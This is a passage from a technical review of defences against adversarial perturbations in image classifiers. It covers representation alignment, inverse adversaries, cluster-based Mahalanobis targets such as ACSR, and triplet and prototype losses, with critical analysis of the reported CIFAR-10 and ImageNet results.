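Both scores improve in every row, which is unusual for a pairwise loss. The gain in robustness is largest without synthetic images, at 2.4 points, and falls to between about half and three-quarters of a point with a million or more. The synthetic images help far more than the alignment does. From the first row to the second, adding a million of them coincides with a gain of eight points, even though the second network is smaller. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and 4 million synthetic images, alignment raised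 one convolutional network's robust accuracy from 54.34 to 56.42 per cent and its clean accuracy from 74.40 to 76.30 per cent.

The networks also became more robust to a kind of perturbation absent from their training. On CIFAR-10 with a million synthetic pictures, accuracy against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5 rose by 2.5 points, over three times the gain under the limit used in training. The method adds only about 4 per cent to training time on CIFAR-10 and 13 per cent on ImageNet, because repeated attacks on the classifier account for most of the computation in adversarial training.

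Huang and colleagues tested whether any good representation would work as the alignment target. When they used a diffusion model's encoder trained to classify noisy pictures instead of denoising them, robust accuracy was 62.62 per cent, below the 63.35 per cent without alignment. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator, gave a small gain, to 63.60 per cent. On ImageNet they also tried three widely used image encoders, DINOv3, MAE and CLIP, the last of which learns from pictures with captions. Training collapsed within a few epochs with each of them, even after they cut the weight of the alignment term from 1.2 to 0.1.

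Their explanation is that those encoders never learned to keep their representations stable under noise. This fits their CIFAR-10 result that a linear classifier on frozen diffusion features withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network, though it still needed adversarial training to withstand large ones. But they did not isolate stability as the cause, and the classifier trained on noisy pictures shows that exposure to noise alone is not enough.

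The plain loss crowded classes together, and alignment with the diffusion model also had the opposite effect. Huang and colleagues counted how many principal components, the directions in which representations vary most, a network needs to keep 99 per cent of its clean accuracy. Without synthetic data, adding alignment raised this number from 14 to 42. The aligned classifier used a wider range of features and was also more robust.

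### Letting the representation follow the input

All these methods treat a change in the representation as an error to correct. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue instead that a robust network must keep the same label under a perturbation, but that its internal representation should change as the image changes. The alignment in their title is between input space and representation space, not between perturbed and clean representations.

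Their argument begins with an experiment using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They picked out the training images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack can get misclassified with a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. Reducing the perturbations on these boundary images to that size, or to zero, barely changed the trained network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on all the other images ruined robustness.

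Wang and colleagues conclude that full-strength perturbations of boundary pictures teach the network nothing useful and only make its decision boundaries more convoluted, so that nearby inputs can have very different representations. A simpler explanation is that if a perturbation of 0.8/255 makes the network misclassify a picture, probably no training could make it classify that picture correctly at 8/255, so trying to do so adds no robustness. This would justify weaker perturbations without implying anything about how input space and representation space relate.

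Their formal target is that, at every layer, the representation moves in proportion to the input. With $\Delta = x'-x$ and any $\mu$ between 0 and 1,

$$f(x+\mu\Delta)-f(x) = \mu\,\big(f(x')-f(x)\big).$$

If the full perturbation moves a representation by 2, half of it should move the representation by 1 in the same direction. This condition restricts how much the path bends but doesn't limit the total distance. A network could satisfy it by moving its representations by 20 or by not moving them at all, so the condition doesn't contradict matching.

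In practice, Wang and colleagues apply this condition to the network's predictions rather than its hidden layers. They make two randomly altered copies of a picture, for instance by cropping and flipping, and attack both. They then blend the two attacked copies and train the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. They derive an expansion of this term for small perturbations, which begins with the network's second derivatives. The term therefore penalizes curvature but not a steep, linear response, so the ordinary adversarial loss used alongside it has to protect against steepness.

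The improvements are small but mostly consistent. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the method, RAAT, raised clean accuracy from 82.92 to 83.69 per cent and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74 to 47.94 per cent, compared with ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.56 to 58.53 per cent and AutoAttack accuracy from 25.02 to 25.65. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy stayed about level and robust accuracy rose by half a point. Building the idea into ReBAT, a stronger existing method, raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and robust accuracy by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10.

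Their main comparisons leave out LBGAT, ARREST and AR-AT, the methods most directly opposed to their view. On the same dataset and network, Waseda and colleagues report scores of 87.82 and 49.02 for AR-AT, both higher than RAAT's. But the two groups' AutoAttack scores for plain adversarial training on that network differ by more than four points, so their training set-ups are too different for the comparison to show whether a representation should stay still or move in a straight line.

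## Building reference distributions from clusters of clean representations

A pairwise loss uses the clean picture's representation as the target even when the network misclassifies that picture. The ResNet-18 networks compared above mislabel between 12 and 19 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 test pictures. If a network classifies a photograph of a dog as "cat" with 60 per cent probability and "dog" with 30 per cent, TRADES pulls the prediction for the perturbed version towards those same probabilities, while its classification loss pushes the prediction for the clean version towards "dog". A clean picture that the network classifies correctly by a narrow margin is also a weak target, because its safe displacement is small and the perturbed version's representation can match it closely yet still fall across the decision boundary.

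### Inverse adversaries

Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2023), in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, looked for this problem in a network trained with TRADES. They split the test pictures by classification loss into an easy half and a hard half. Under a 20-step PGD attack, accuracy on the two halves differed by 73.6 points. Overall accuracy was about 52 per cent, which implies roughly 89 per cent on the easy half and 15 per cent on the hard half. Pictures near a decision boundary are easier to attack whatever the training loss, so the gap doesn't prove that bad targets are the cause.

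Their remedy is to improve the clean picture before using it as a target. They run PGD in reverse, changing the pixels in whichever direction lowers the loss:

$$\check{x}^{t+1} = \Pi\big(\check{x}^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L_{\text{inv}}(\check{x}^t, y))\big).$$

The result $\check{x}$ is an inverse adversary, a picture that looks the same as the original but that the network classifies more confidently and more often correctly. The size limit is 4/255, half the attacker's. The loss $L_{\text{inv}}$ adds to the classification loss a term that keeps the hidden representation near that of the clean picture and away from that of the perturbed one. The network then trains on

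$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\check{x})\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

Computing an inverse adversary for every picture takes about as long as the attack. Dong and colleagues therefore keep one inverse perturbation per class, update it by one step per batch, and add it to every picture of that class. They also average each picture's target probabilities over training, with 90 per cent of the weight on the old value, so that the target changes slowly. A version that needs less compute calculates the targets at one point in training and then freezes them.

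| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.45 | 48.88 |
| Inverse perturbation for each picture | 83.97 | 48.33 |
| One inverse perturbation per class | 85.19 | 47.63 |
| Full method | 85.01 | 49.11 |
| Full method, frozen targets | 84.98 | 49.05 |

The full method scores 2.6 points higher than TRADES on clean accuracy and a negligible 0.23 points higher on robustness. Both versions without the hidden-representation term and the averaging are less robust than TRADES, so better targets alone did not make the network more robust. The comparison also mixes two changes, because TRADES applies its classification loss to clean images and Dong and colleagues apply theirs to perturbed ones.

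The gains are larger on CIFAR-100, where the method raised clean accuracy from 54.36 to 59.55 per cent and robust accuracy from 23.14 to 25.73 per cent. Networks mislabel far more clean images on this dataset, so the larger gains fit the argument that wrong targets do harm. Against perturbations larger than 8/255, the limit used in training, the TRADES network was more robust than the one trained with this method.

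### Averages as targets

Averaging over many clean pictures is a simpler way to correct bad targets. The logit gap between two classes is a linear function of the representation, plus a constant, so the gap at a mean representation equals the mean of the gaps. For example, if the "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit is −1, 1, 3, 6 and 6 on five dog pictures, the gap at the mean of their representations is 3. This mean is a safer target for the first two pictures than their own clean representations, the first of which the network mislabels. The argument requires the mean and the last layer to come from the same network.

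Silva, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Clustering of Robust Semantic Representations for Adversarial Image Purification*, build their targets this way, but with several means per class. Their method, ACSR, is meant to protect the filters that social networks use to block unlawful or adult pictures. Its first stage uses only clean pictures:

1. Train an ordinary network, without any adversarial training.
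2. Run every training picture through it and store the last hidden representation.
3. Divide the stored representations by class.
4. Group the representations within each class with K-means, and use the elbow method to choose the number of groups.
5. Store the mean and the covariance matrix of each group.

The stored distributions then serve as targets for a second network, which trains on perturbed pictures. (ACSR also stores small image patterns from each cluster, which it later uses to repair attacked pictures.)

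Silva and colleagues cluster the representations because they expect the pictures of a class to vary too much for a single mean and covariance to describe them. For example, the representations of a class might be single numbers that form two groups, one with 1, 2 and 3 and the other with 11, 12 and 13. The overall mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 5.1, so a perturbed picture at 17 is only 2 standard deviations from the mean, even though the nearest clean picture is at 13. The upper group has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 0.82, which puts 17 at 6.1 standard deviations from that group's mean. Clustering therefore limits much more tightly where a representation may end up.

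### K-means and the elbow

For a chosen number of clusters $k$, K-means looks for the $k$ centres that minimise the within-cluster sum of squares,

$$\mathrm{SSE}_k = \sum_i \min_j \|z_i - \mu_j\|^2,$$

which adds up each point's squared distance to its nearest centre. Finding the best centres is NP-hard in general, as Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, notes, so the standard algorithm settles for a good solution. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

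With the six numbers above and starting centres at 1 and 2, the first round assigns only 1 to the first centre. The other five points go to the second centre, which moves to their mean, 8.2. The boundary between the centres is now at 4.6, so 2 and 3 switch to the first cluster. The centres move to 2 and 12, and the algorithm stops.

The sum of squares always falls as $k$ grows, down to zero when every point has its own centre. The elbow method plots it against $k$ and picks the $k$ at which the curve stops falling steeply. The following table gives the lowest possible sum of squares for the two groups and for six evenly spaced numbers.

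| Clusters | 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 70 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

The first column has a clear elbow at two. But the second column also falls steeply and then flattens, and a reader of the plot would probably pick two or three clusters even though the data has none. This is Schubert's main complaint about the elbow method. He tried eight automatic versions of it on toy data, and all of them found clusters in evenly spread points.

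Better criteria have existed since the 1970s. The variance ratio criterion compares the spread that the clusters explain with the spread that remains, allowing for the number of clusters and the number of points $n$:

$$\mathrm{VRC}_k = \frac{\mathrm{SSE}_1-\mathrm{SSE}_k}{k-1} \Big/ \frac{\mathrm{SSE}_k}{n-k}.$$

The score peaks at 150 for the grouped numbers, with two clusters, and at only 16 for the evenly spaced ones, with three. The second peak still gives a number of clusters, but its low value is a reason to doubt that number. In Schubert's comparison, a corrected form of the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes every extra centre, found the right number on all five toy data sets, including when there was only one cluster.

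The elbow is harder to see with hidden representations than with such toy data because they have many more dimensions. Schubert cites a rule that the sum of squares for unclustered data falls in proportion to $k^{-2/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. Going from one cluster to two therefore leaves 25 per cent of the sum in one dimension and 87 per cent in ten. If a class varies in many directions, the curve may have no visible elbow, and the number of clusters then depends on the judgment of whoever reads the plot.

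### Do classes contain real clusters?

Neural collapse is a good reason to doubt that the last hidden layer has clusters within a class. When training continues well after the network labels every training picture correctly, the representations of each class converge towards a single point. If this collapse were complete, any clusters K-means found within a class would reflect only noise.

The collapse isn't complete, and the small variation left inside each cluster can still separate finer classes. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) showed this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and training a ResNet-18 on the merged labels until its representations had collapsed into five clusters. For each pair, they reduced the representations to two dimensions and used K-means to split them into two clusters. A linear classifier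 trained on the recovered labels was over 93 per cent accurate on the original ten classes, about as good as a network trained with all ten labels.

This supports ACSR's premise that clusters within a class can correspond to real kinds of picture. But the conditions were favourable. Yang and colleagues knew that each class contained two groups, the groups were as different as airplanes and dogs, and K-means ran on a two-dimensional map designed to bring out groups. It is much less certain that K-means would separate terriers from greyhounds in the full representation.

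Silva and colleagues also assume that a network with high accuracy must separate the classes well in representation space. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness*, found a counterexample. They took an ordinary ResNet-18 with 95.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, ran K-means on its last hidden representations, and classified pictures by their distances to the cluster centres. Accuracy fell to 21.6 per cent. A linear layer can separate classes along a few directions even when distances over all directions predict the class poorly.

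That figure is surprisingly low and hard to reconcile with research on neural collapse, where the nearest class mean predicts the network's label almost perfectly on training images. The networks in that research train for much longer, which may explain part of the difference. Anyone who builds references from an ordinary network can check this with little computation by measuring how often the nearest cluster belongs to the right class.

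### When the covariance matrix has no inverse

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of a cluster records how much its members vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of a representation $z$ from the cluster is

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)},$$

so it requires the inverse of $\Sigma$. The inverse exists only if the cluster varies at least a little in every direction, and $n$ pictures can vary in at most $n-1$ directions around their mean. Silva and colleagues give about 1,300 training pictures per ImageNet class and at least 2,048 dimensions for the representations of current networks. Even a whole class therefore leaves at least 749 directions without any variation. Four equal clusters of 325 pictures would leave at least 1,724 such directions each.

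Silva and colleagues found that some clusters had covariance matrices with no inverse. They attributed this to near-perfect correlation between some features, although the small number of pictures would be enough to cause it. They used the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse instead, which inverts the variance in every direction where it is nonzero and assigns zero to the other directions. This solves the numerical problem, but the distance then ignores any movement in the directions with zero variance.

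Take a cluster of three representations, $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$. Its mean is $(2,2)$ and its covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 2/3 \\ 2/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance is 4/3 along the diagonal line through the points and zero at right angles to it. The point $(5,-1)$ differs from the mean by $(3,-3)$, a Euclidean distance of 4.24 in the direction with zero variance. Its Mahalanobis distance with the pseudo-inverse is 0, the same as for the mean. The point $(5,5)$, equally far from the mean but on the line, has a Mahalanobis distance of 3.67.

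Movement in the direction of $(5,-1)$ should instead count as the more suspicious, because no clean picture in the cluster varies in that direction. Such movement can also change the predicted label. Suppose the correct class leads a rival by $4 - z_1 + z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two coordinates. The lead is 4 at all three clean points and −2 at $(5,-1)$, so the network mislabels a representation that is perfect under the alignment loss.

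The pseudo-inverse is also unstable. If the three points had a variance of just 0.0001 across the line, the matrix would have an inverse and the distance of $(5,-1)$ would be 424. The result can therefore depend on the threshold below which the software treats a variance as zero. Neural collapse makes such tiny variances likely even in clusters with many pictures.

Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix prevents both extremes. With a constant of 0.1, the variance across the line becomes 0.1 and the distance of $(5,-1)$ becomes $\sqrt{18/0.1} \approx 13.4$, while that of $(5,5)$ drops slightly to 3.5. *COMBOOD* (2026), a paper on detecting inputs unlike the training data, uses this kind of regularised distance. The result depends heavily on the constant, which alone sets the penalty in the missing directions. For $(5,-1)$, a constant of 0.01 gives a distance of 42.4 and a constant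 of 1 gives 4.24, which is the ordinary distance.

Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage chooses the amount from the data. Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026), in *MM++*, use it for the same detection problem, replacing the covariance matrix with

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrink}} = (1-\gamma)\,\Sigma + \gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I.$$

The second term assigns the average variance to each of the $d$ directions, and a formula sets $\gamma$ to minimise the expected squared error of the estimate. With an illustrative $\gamma = 0.1$, the distance of $(5,-1)$ is 16.4. Because the added variance is proportional to the cluster's own variance, halving every representation leaves all the distances unchanged. If a fixed constant were added instead, a network could reduce the penalty by shrinking its representations, provided the references shrank with them.

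Another option is to keep a separate mean for each class but pool the deviations of all classes into one covariance matrix. *MahaVar* (2026) describes this as the standard method for Mahalanobis detectors, and Hossain and colleagues combine it with shrinkage. Pooling allows the covariance to be estimated from all of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images, which is more than enough for 2,048 dimensions, but it assumes that every class spreads in the same way.

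Müller and Hein (2025) tested that assumption on large ImageNet classifiers in *Mahalanobis++*. They measured how far the variances of individual classes deviate from the pooled variance and got scores of 0.26 and 0.24 for two networks but only 0.05 for a third. In the first two, the lengths of the representations also varied much more than a normal distribution would predict. Rescaling every representation to length 1 lowered those two scores to 0.12 and 0.15. They were trying to detect unfamiliar inputs, some of which go undetected when the fit is bad. In an alignment loss, a bad fit would put too much pressure on some classes and too little on others.

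### One mean, several means or fixed points

With a nearest-centre classifier, the positions of the centres determine how far a representation can safely move. Alfarra and colleagues derive the distance from $z$ to the boundary between its own centre $\mu_y$ and a rival centre $\mu_k$:

$$\frac{\|z-\mu_k\|^2 - \|z-\mu_y\|^2}{2\,\|\mu_k-\mu_y\|}.$$

Dividing the distance a representation can safely move by the encoder's Lipschitz constant gives a safe perturbation size for the input. A representation at its own centre can move up to half the distance to the nearest rival centre before the predicted class changes. If a class has centres at 2 and 12 and the only rival centre is at 8, the safe distances at the two centres are 3 and 2. A single centre at 7 would leave only 0.5. Several centres can therefore help a nearest-centre classifier considerably. An ordinary linear layer gains less from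 them. If it assigns two representations to the same class, it also assigns every point between them to that class, so it can't assign both sides of a rival's region to one class.

A single mean per class is a reasonable default for a linear layer. It needs no choice of $k$ and leaves as many pictures as possible for estimating the covariance, but the encoder has to discard the differences between pictures of the same class. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* that ordinary adversarial training already moves in this direction. In networks trained until they fitted all the perturbed training pictures, the clean and perturbed means of each class coincided without any alignment loss, though the perturbed representations remained more spread out around the shared mean than the clean ones.

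However, robustness does not require tight clusters. The networks that Su and colleagues trained with TRADES fitted the training data as well as the adversarially trained networks did, but were about ten times further from full collapse on the measures used. On test data, the clusters did not collapse even in ordinary networks, and they were further still from collapse in robustly trained ones. A loss that forces every training picture onto its class mean may therefore achieve much less on new pictures.

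Class centres can also be fixed in advance instead of estimated. In *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018) give each class a normal distribution whose mean is the class's one-hot vector. An encoder learns to place each picture near the centre of its class, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the picture from that position. The method treats an input as an attack if its Mahalanobis distance from the predicted class's centre is too large. Fixing the centres prevents them from drifting together during training. But they are all equally far apart, so the centre for cats is no closer to the one for dogs than to the one for trucks, and the network loses whatever it would have learned about such similarities.

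Well-placed centres make the encoder robust only when training also pulls perturbed images towards them. In *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020), Joe, Hamm and colleagues trained a network to place handwritten digits at one-hot centres and then attacked it. The perturbed digits clustered near the centres of the wrong classes, where they overlapped the clean clusters. They found the same overlap in an ordinary classifier and in the detector of Ghosh and colleagues.

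Alfarra and colleagues mention that centres can also be prototypes that training adjusts together with the weights. Because prototypes don't have to be the mean of anything, training can move them apart, but they may all converge on one point unless the loss includes a term that separates them.

A Gaussian mixture is the most flexible choice. It gives each component its own mean, covariance and weight, and assigns a picture to several components in proportion to their probabilities instead of choosing the nearest. Each full covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions has about 2.1 million separate numbers to estimate, so the shortage of pictures matters most here. Müller and Hein report that mixtures have worked as detectors on small data sets when the training was changed, but that attempts to fit them to existing ImageNet networks have so far failed.

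### Where the reference comes from, and when to update it

ACSR takes its clusters from a network with no robustness. Su and colleagues found that the class means of such a network point in directions about 96 degrees apart on CIFAR-10. An attack moves a picture's representation almost exactly into the direction of a wrong class's mean, even though the attack is designed only to raise the loss on the correct class. Su and colleagues call this cluster leaping.

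This doesn't make the training targets unusable, because they come from clean images, the label determines each target's class, and nobody attacks the network that produced them. The methods in the previous section that learned from an ordinary network worked well with such targets. But as with any frozen ordinary classifier, some of the network's clusters may differ only in details that a perturbation can erase.

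The second network also need not arrange its representations as the first one did. Two networks can be equally accurate while feature 17 responds to fur in one and to wheels in the other. Matching a mean from the first network then forces the second to copy an arbitrary arrangement, which is much easier if it starts from the first network's weights. This may partly explain why ACSR's training did relatively poorly from random initial weights.

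Earlier layers of an ordinary network might be a better source of reference distributions. Su and colleagues classified perturbed pictures by the nearest class mean in each layer. Accuracy was about 40 per cent in the early layers, although the full network got none of those pictures right. But the attack targeted the full network's output, and an attack on the early-layer classifier itself could well reduce that accuracy.

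Clusters computed from the network being trained avoid the mismatch between two networks, but they go out of date as the weights change. ClusTR, by Alfarra and colleagues, reruns K-means after every epoch with two clusters per class. Its loss pulls each image towards the nearest centre of its own class and pushes it away from the centres of other classes, which stops the network from satisfying the loss by merging all the classes. Combined with a one-step form of TRADES, ClusTR reached 74.04 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD. Accuracy fell to 66.52 per cent when Alfarra and colleagues attacked the clustering loss instead of the usual classification loss, so the first figure overstated the network's robustness, and the second may too. Since every run used two clusters per class, the results don't show whether the second cluster helped.

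Recomputing the clusters takes little compute compared with generating the attacks. The main risk is that an image near the border between two clusters may switch clusters, making its target jump between epochs. A running average of the means, like the one Dong and colleagues apply to their target probabilities, would make these jumps smaller. On CIFAR-10, their frozen targets performed almost as well as the updated ones, and slightly better when they trained with larger perturbation limits, but they froze the targets only after the network had trained for a while. Freezing at that stage keeps the references in the network's own coordinates, whereas ACSR takes its references from a separate network, whose coordinates may differ.

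## Training perturbed inputs towards a class or cluster

A stored cluster becomes a training target once a loss measures how far each perturbed picture's representation lies from it. In ACSR, Silva and colleagues add this measure to ordinary adversarial training. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance matrix of the cluster that contains the clean picture, and let $z'$ be the representation of the perturbed one. Apart from a routine penalty on large weights, the loss is

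$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y) + \alpha\sqrt{(z'-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z'-\mu)}.$$

The first term is the classification loss on the perturbed image. The second is the Mahalanobis distance from the cluster, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Silva and colleagues suspect that ordinary adversarial training leaves the representations fragile and only teaches the final layers to label displaced representations correctly. They add the distance term so that the encoder itself has to undo the displacement.

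The gradient of the distance $d$ with respect to $z'$ is $\Sigma^{-1}(z'-\mu)/d$, so its size depends heavily on the direction of the movement. Suppose a cluster has a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and a perturbation moves the representation away from the mean by 2 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The distance is $\sqrt{1+4} \approx 2.24$. The gradient is about 0.22 in the first direction and 8.9 in the second, so training pushes back forty times as hard against the smaller movement. That helps if attacks mostly move representations in directions where clean pictures hardly vary. But if the difference between two classes' weight vectors lies along the wide direction, the loss does little to reduce the movement that changes the label.

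The distance isn't squared, so doubling the whole displacement leaves the gradient unchanged. Pictures that the attack has moved furthest get no extra pull.

### ACSR on CIFAR-10

Silva and colleagues trained a wide residual network starting from random weights, from weights produced by earlier adversarial training, and from weights produced by TRADES. The training perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 0.3. In the table below, BIM is an older attack, related to PGD, that starts from the clean image. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small perturbation that raises another class's logit above that of the correct class.

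| Starting weights | Cluster term | Clean | PGD | BIM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | No | 79.06 | 66.74 | 61.25 | 50.46 |
| Adversarially trained | Yes | 79.79 | 67.43 | 62.59 | 50.74 |
| Random | No | 75.63 | 65.55 | 57.86 | 52.26 |
| Random | Yes | 77.36 | 66.99 | 60.52 | 39.66 |
| TRADES | Yes | 87.56 | 73.60 | 75.27 | 56.30 |

When training started from adversarially trained weights, the cluster term raised accuracy by 0.7 points under PGD and 0.3 under the Carlini–Wagner attack. These gains are weak evidence of any effect, because chance alone shifts accuracy by about half a point on a test set of 10,000 images.

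With random starting weights, accuracy rose by 1.4 points under PGD but fell by 12.6 under the Carlini–Wagner attack. In every row, the Carlini–Wagner attack was the strongest tried, so the cluster term made the network considerably less robust. The two results may differ because the term changed the scale of the logits. When the correct class leads by a wide margin, its softmax probability is close to 1 and the gradient that PGD follows almost vanishes. The Carlini–Wagner attack doesn't have this problem because it works on the logits directly.

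The network that started from TRADES gives the best results. But the comparison omits TRADES without the cluster term, so the 73.60 per cent may be due entirely to the starting weights.

The baseline is also weak. The undefended network kept 27.68 per cent accuracy under PGD, whereas undefended networks usually fall to about zero under perturbations of 8/255, so the attack must have been mild. The network's clean accuracy was only 86.36 per cent, while Mądry and colleagues got 95.2 per cent from a similar architecture. Every run with the term used both several clusters per class and the Mahalanobis distance, so we can't tell from the results whether either is better than plain distance from a single class mean.

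### Purifying the picture

Silva and colleagues don't present this training as a standalone defence. They use the robust network to choose how to repair a picture before another network classifies it:

1. Compute the picture's representation with the robust network, and find the nearest stored cluster.
2. Split the picture into a smooth part, which holds the broad areas of colour, and the remaining fine detail.
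3. Rebuild the fine detail out of small patterns learned from that cluster's clean pictures.
4. Add the smooth part back, and give the result to the classifier.

The rebuilt detail consists of clean patterns, so most of a faint perturbation should disappear. On CIFAR-10, purification raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 9.36 to 87.50 per cent. It also raised the accuracy of a filter for adult pictures under the DeepFool attack from 5.76 to 80.76 per cent.

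These attackers knew the classifier but did not know that anything would alter the picture before it was classified. Silva and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot get gradients through the rebuilding step. But in their survey of earlier defences, they describe how a neural network can approximate such a transformation and supply the gradients. Attacks that only query the system don't need gradients at all. An attacker who knew about the defence could also try to make it choose the wrong cluster, since pictures rebuilt from the wrong cluster come out worse.

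Larger perturbations defeat the method even without such knowledge, because they affect the smooth part, which purification does not change. Silva and colleagues plot accuracy for perturbations that change each colour value by up to 0.005, about a sixth of the usual limit of 8/255.

### Pulling towards one picture and away from another

ACSR pulls a perturbed image towards its own class but does not push it away from the class that the attack has moved it into. Mao and colleagues found that in an undefended network, the representations of perturbed trucks misclassified as birds lay in the middle of those of clean birds. Adversarial training and logit pairing moved some of them out, but most stayed.

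To measure this, they took the perturbed pictures that a network assigned to a wrong class and calculated their average distance from the clean pictures of that class. They divided this by the average distance among those clean pictures. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratio for an adversarially trained network was 0.995, so the misclassified pictures were on average slightly closer to the clean pictures of the wrong class than those clean pictures were to one another.

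Their remedy borrows the triplet loss, a standard tool for learning distances between pictures. Each triplet has an anchor, a positive from the same class and a negative from a different one. The anchor is the perturbed picture, with representation $z'$. The positive $z_p$ and the negative $z_n$ are representations of clean pictures:

$$\big[D(z',z_p) - D(z',z_n) + m\big]_+ .$$

$D$ is a distance based on the angle between two representations, $m$ is a margin, and the bracket is zero when its content is negative. The loss is therefore zero once the negative is at least $m$ further away than the positive. Training minimizes the sum of this loss, the classification loss on the perturbed picture, and a small penalty on the lengths of the three representations. PGD perturbs the picture to increase only the classification loss.

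A triplet changes the network only if its negative is close enough to the perturbed picture. Suppose the positive is at a distance of 0.30 and the margin is 0.10. A random negative is likely to be far away, say at 0.50. Then 0.30 − 0.50 + 0.10 is −0.10, so the loss is zero. A negative at 0.32 gives a loss of 0.08, and the gradient pushes the perturbed picture away from the class it is closest to being mistaken for. Mao and colleagues therefore use the nearest picture of another class in the current batch. They don't search the whole training set because that would take too long and because very hard negatives are known to slow training.

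| CIFAR-10 method | Clean | PGD, 1 random start | PGD, 20 random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14 | 45.72 | 45.21 |
| Logit pairing | 89.79 | 48.50 | 45.98 |
| Triplets, random negative | 81.02 | 49.94 | 45.55 |
| Triplets, nearest negative | 86.21 | 51.59 | 50.03 |

With one random start, all three additions seem to help. When PGD is run from 20 starts and the evaluation counts the worst result for each picture, logit pairing is only 0.8 points ahead of adversarial training, and triplets with random negatives only 0.3. The nearest-negative version keeps a lead of 4.8 points. However, extra starts strengthen the attack only modestly, and the drop of more than four points for random negatives is a reason to be cautious about every figure in the middle column.

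Mao and colleagues also varied how many pictures they searched for a negative. Increasing the number from 1 to 250 raised clean accuracy from 81.02 to 86.38 per cent and robust accuracy under an attack with momentum from 49.63 to 50.31 per cent. Robust accuracy peaked at 50.74 per cent with 1,000 pictures. With 2,000, it fell to 49.79 per cent, and each training step took over three times as long as with random negatives. Using the clean picture as the anchor and the perturbed one as the positive lowered accuracy by about a point.

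The method did less well on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset. Robust accuracy under PGD with 20 starts rose from 19.25 to 20.47 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 44.77 to 40.89 per cent.

### Prototypes that training moves apart

A triplet compares three pictures at a time. With one prototype per class, every perturbed picture has the same few points to approach or avoid. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, train the prototypes along with the network. For $K$ classes with prototypes $c_1, \dots, c_K$, their prototype conformity loss is

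$$\|z-c_y\| - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\Big(\|z-c_j\| + \|c_y-c_j\|\Big).$$

The first distance pulls a picture towards its own prototype. The other two push the picture and its prototype away from the prototypes of all other classes. Training also uses the usual classification loss.

Mustafa and colleagues justify the wide separation with a geometric argument. Each picture has a set of representations that an attacker can reach within the size limit. If the sets for pictures of different classes never overlap, a decision boundary can run between them. If no set extends further than $\lambda$ from its centre, a margin of more than $2\lambda$ between the closest pictures of different classes guarantees robustness.

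The argument is correct, but $\lambda$ depends on the encoder, and wider separation can increase it. Suppose two classes have prototypes at −1 and 1 on a line, and every clean picture sits on its prototype. The loss per picture is $0-(2+2) = -4$. If the network multiplies all its representations and prototypes by ten, the loss falls to −40. The displacement that an attack causes also grows tenfold, so the network is as fragile as before. The loss has no lowest value, so something else in training has to stop the growth. A plain matching loss has the opposite fault, since shrinking every representation reduces it.

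On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 0.03 (just under 8/255), a network trained with the loss but without adversarial training reached 90.45 per cent accuracy on clean images and 27.2 per cent under 10-step PGD. A network with ordinary training reached 90.80 per cent and 0.01 per cent. Using the loss and adding PGD-perturbed images to the training data raised accuracy to 91.89 per cent on clean images and 46.7 per cent under attack. At a limit of 0.02, Mustafa and colleagues report 58.5 per cent accuracy under attack for the loss combined with adversarial training, and 48.5 per cent for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

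They apply the loss at three depths, using small side branches that map each layer's output to a shorter vector. With the loss only at the last hidden layer and no adversarial training, accuracy under PGD was 13.56 per cent. Adding the loss at the two preceding stages, one at a time, raised accuracy to 20.70 and then 27.23 per cent. At the first layer, the loss did not improve robustness and cut clean accuracy to 74.30 per cent. Early layers respond to edges and colours that many classes share, so forcing the classes apart there probably destroys useful information.

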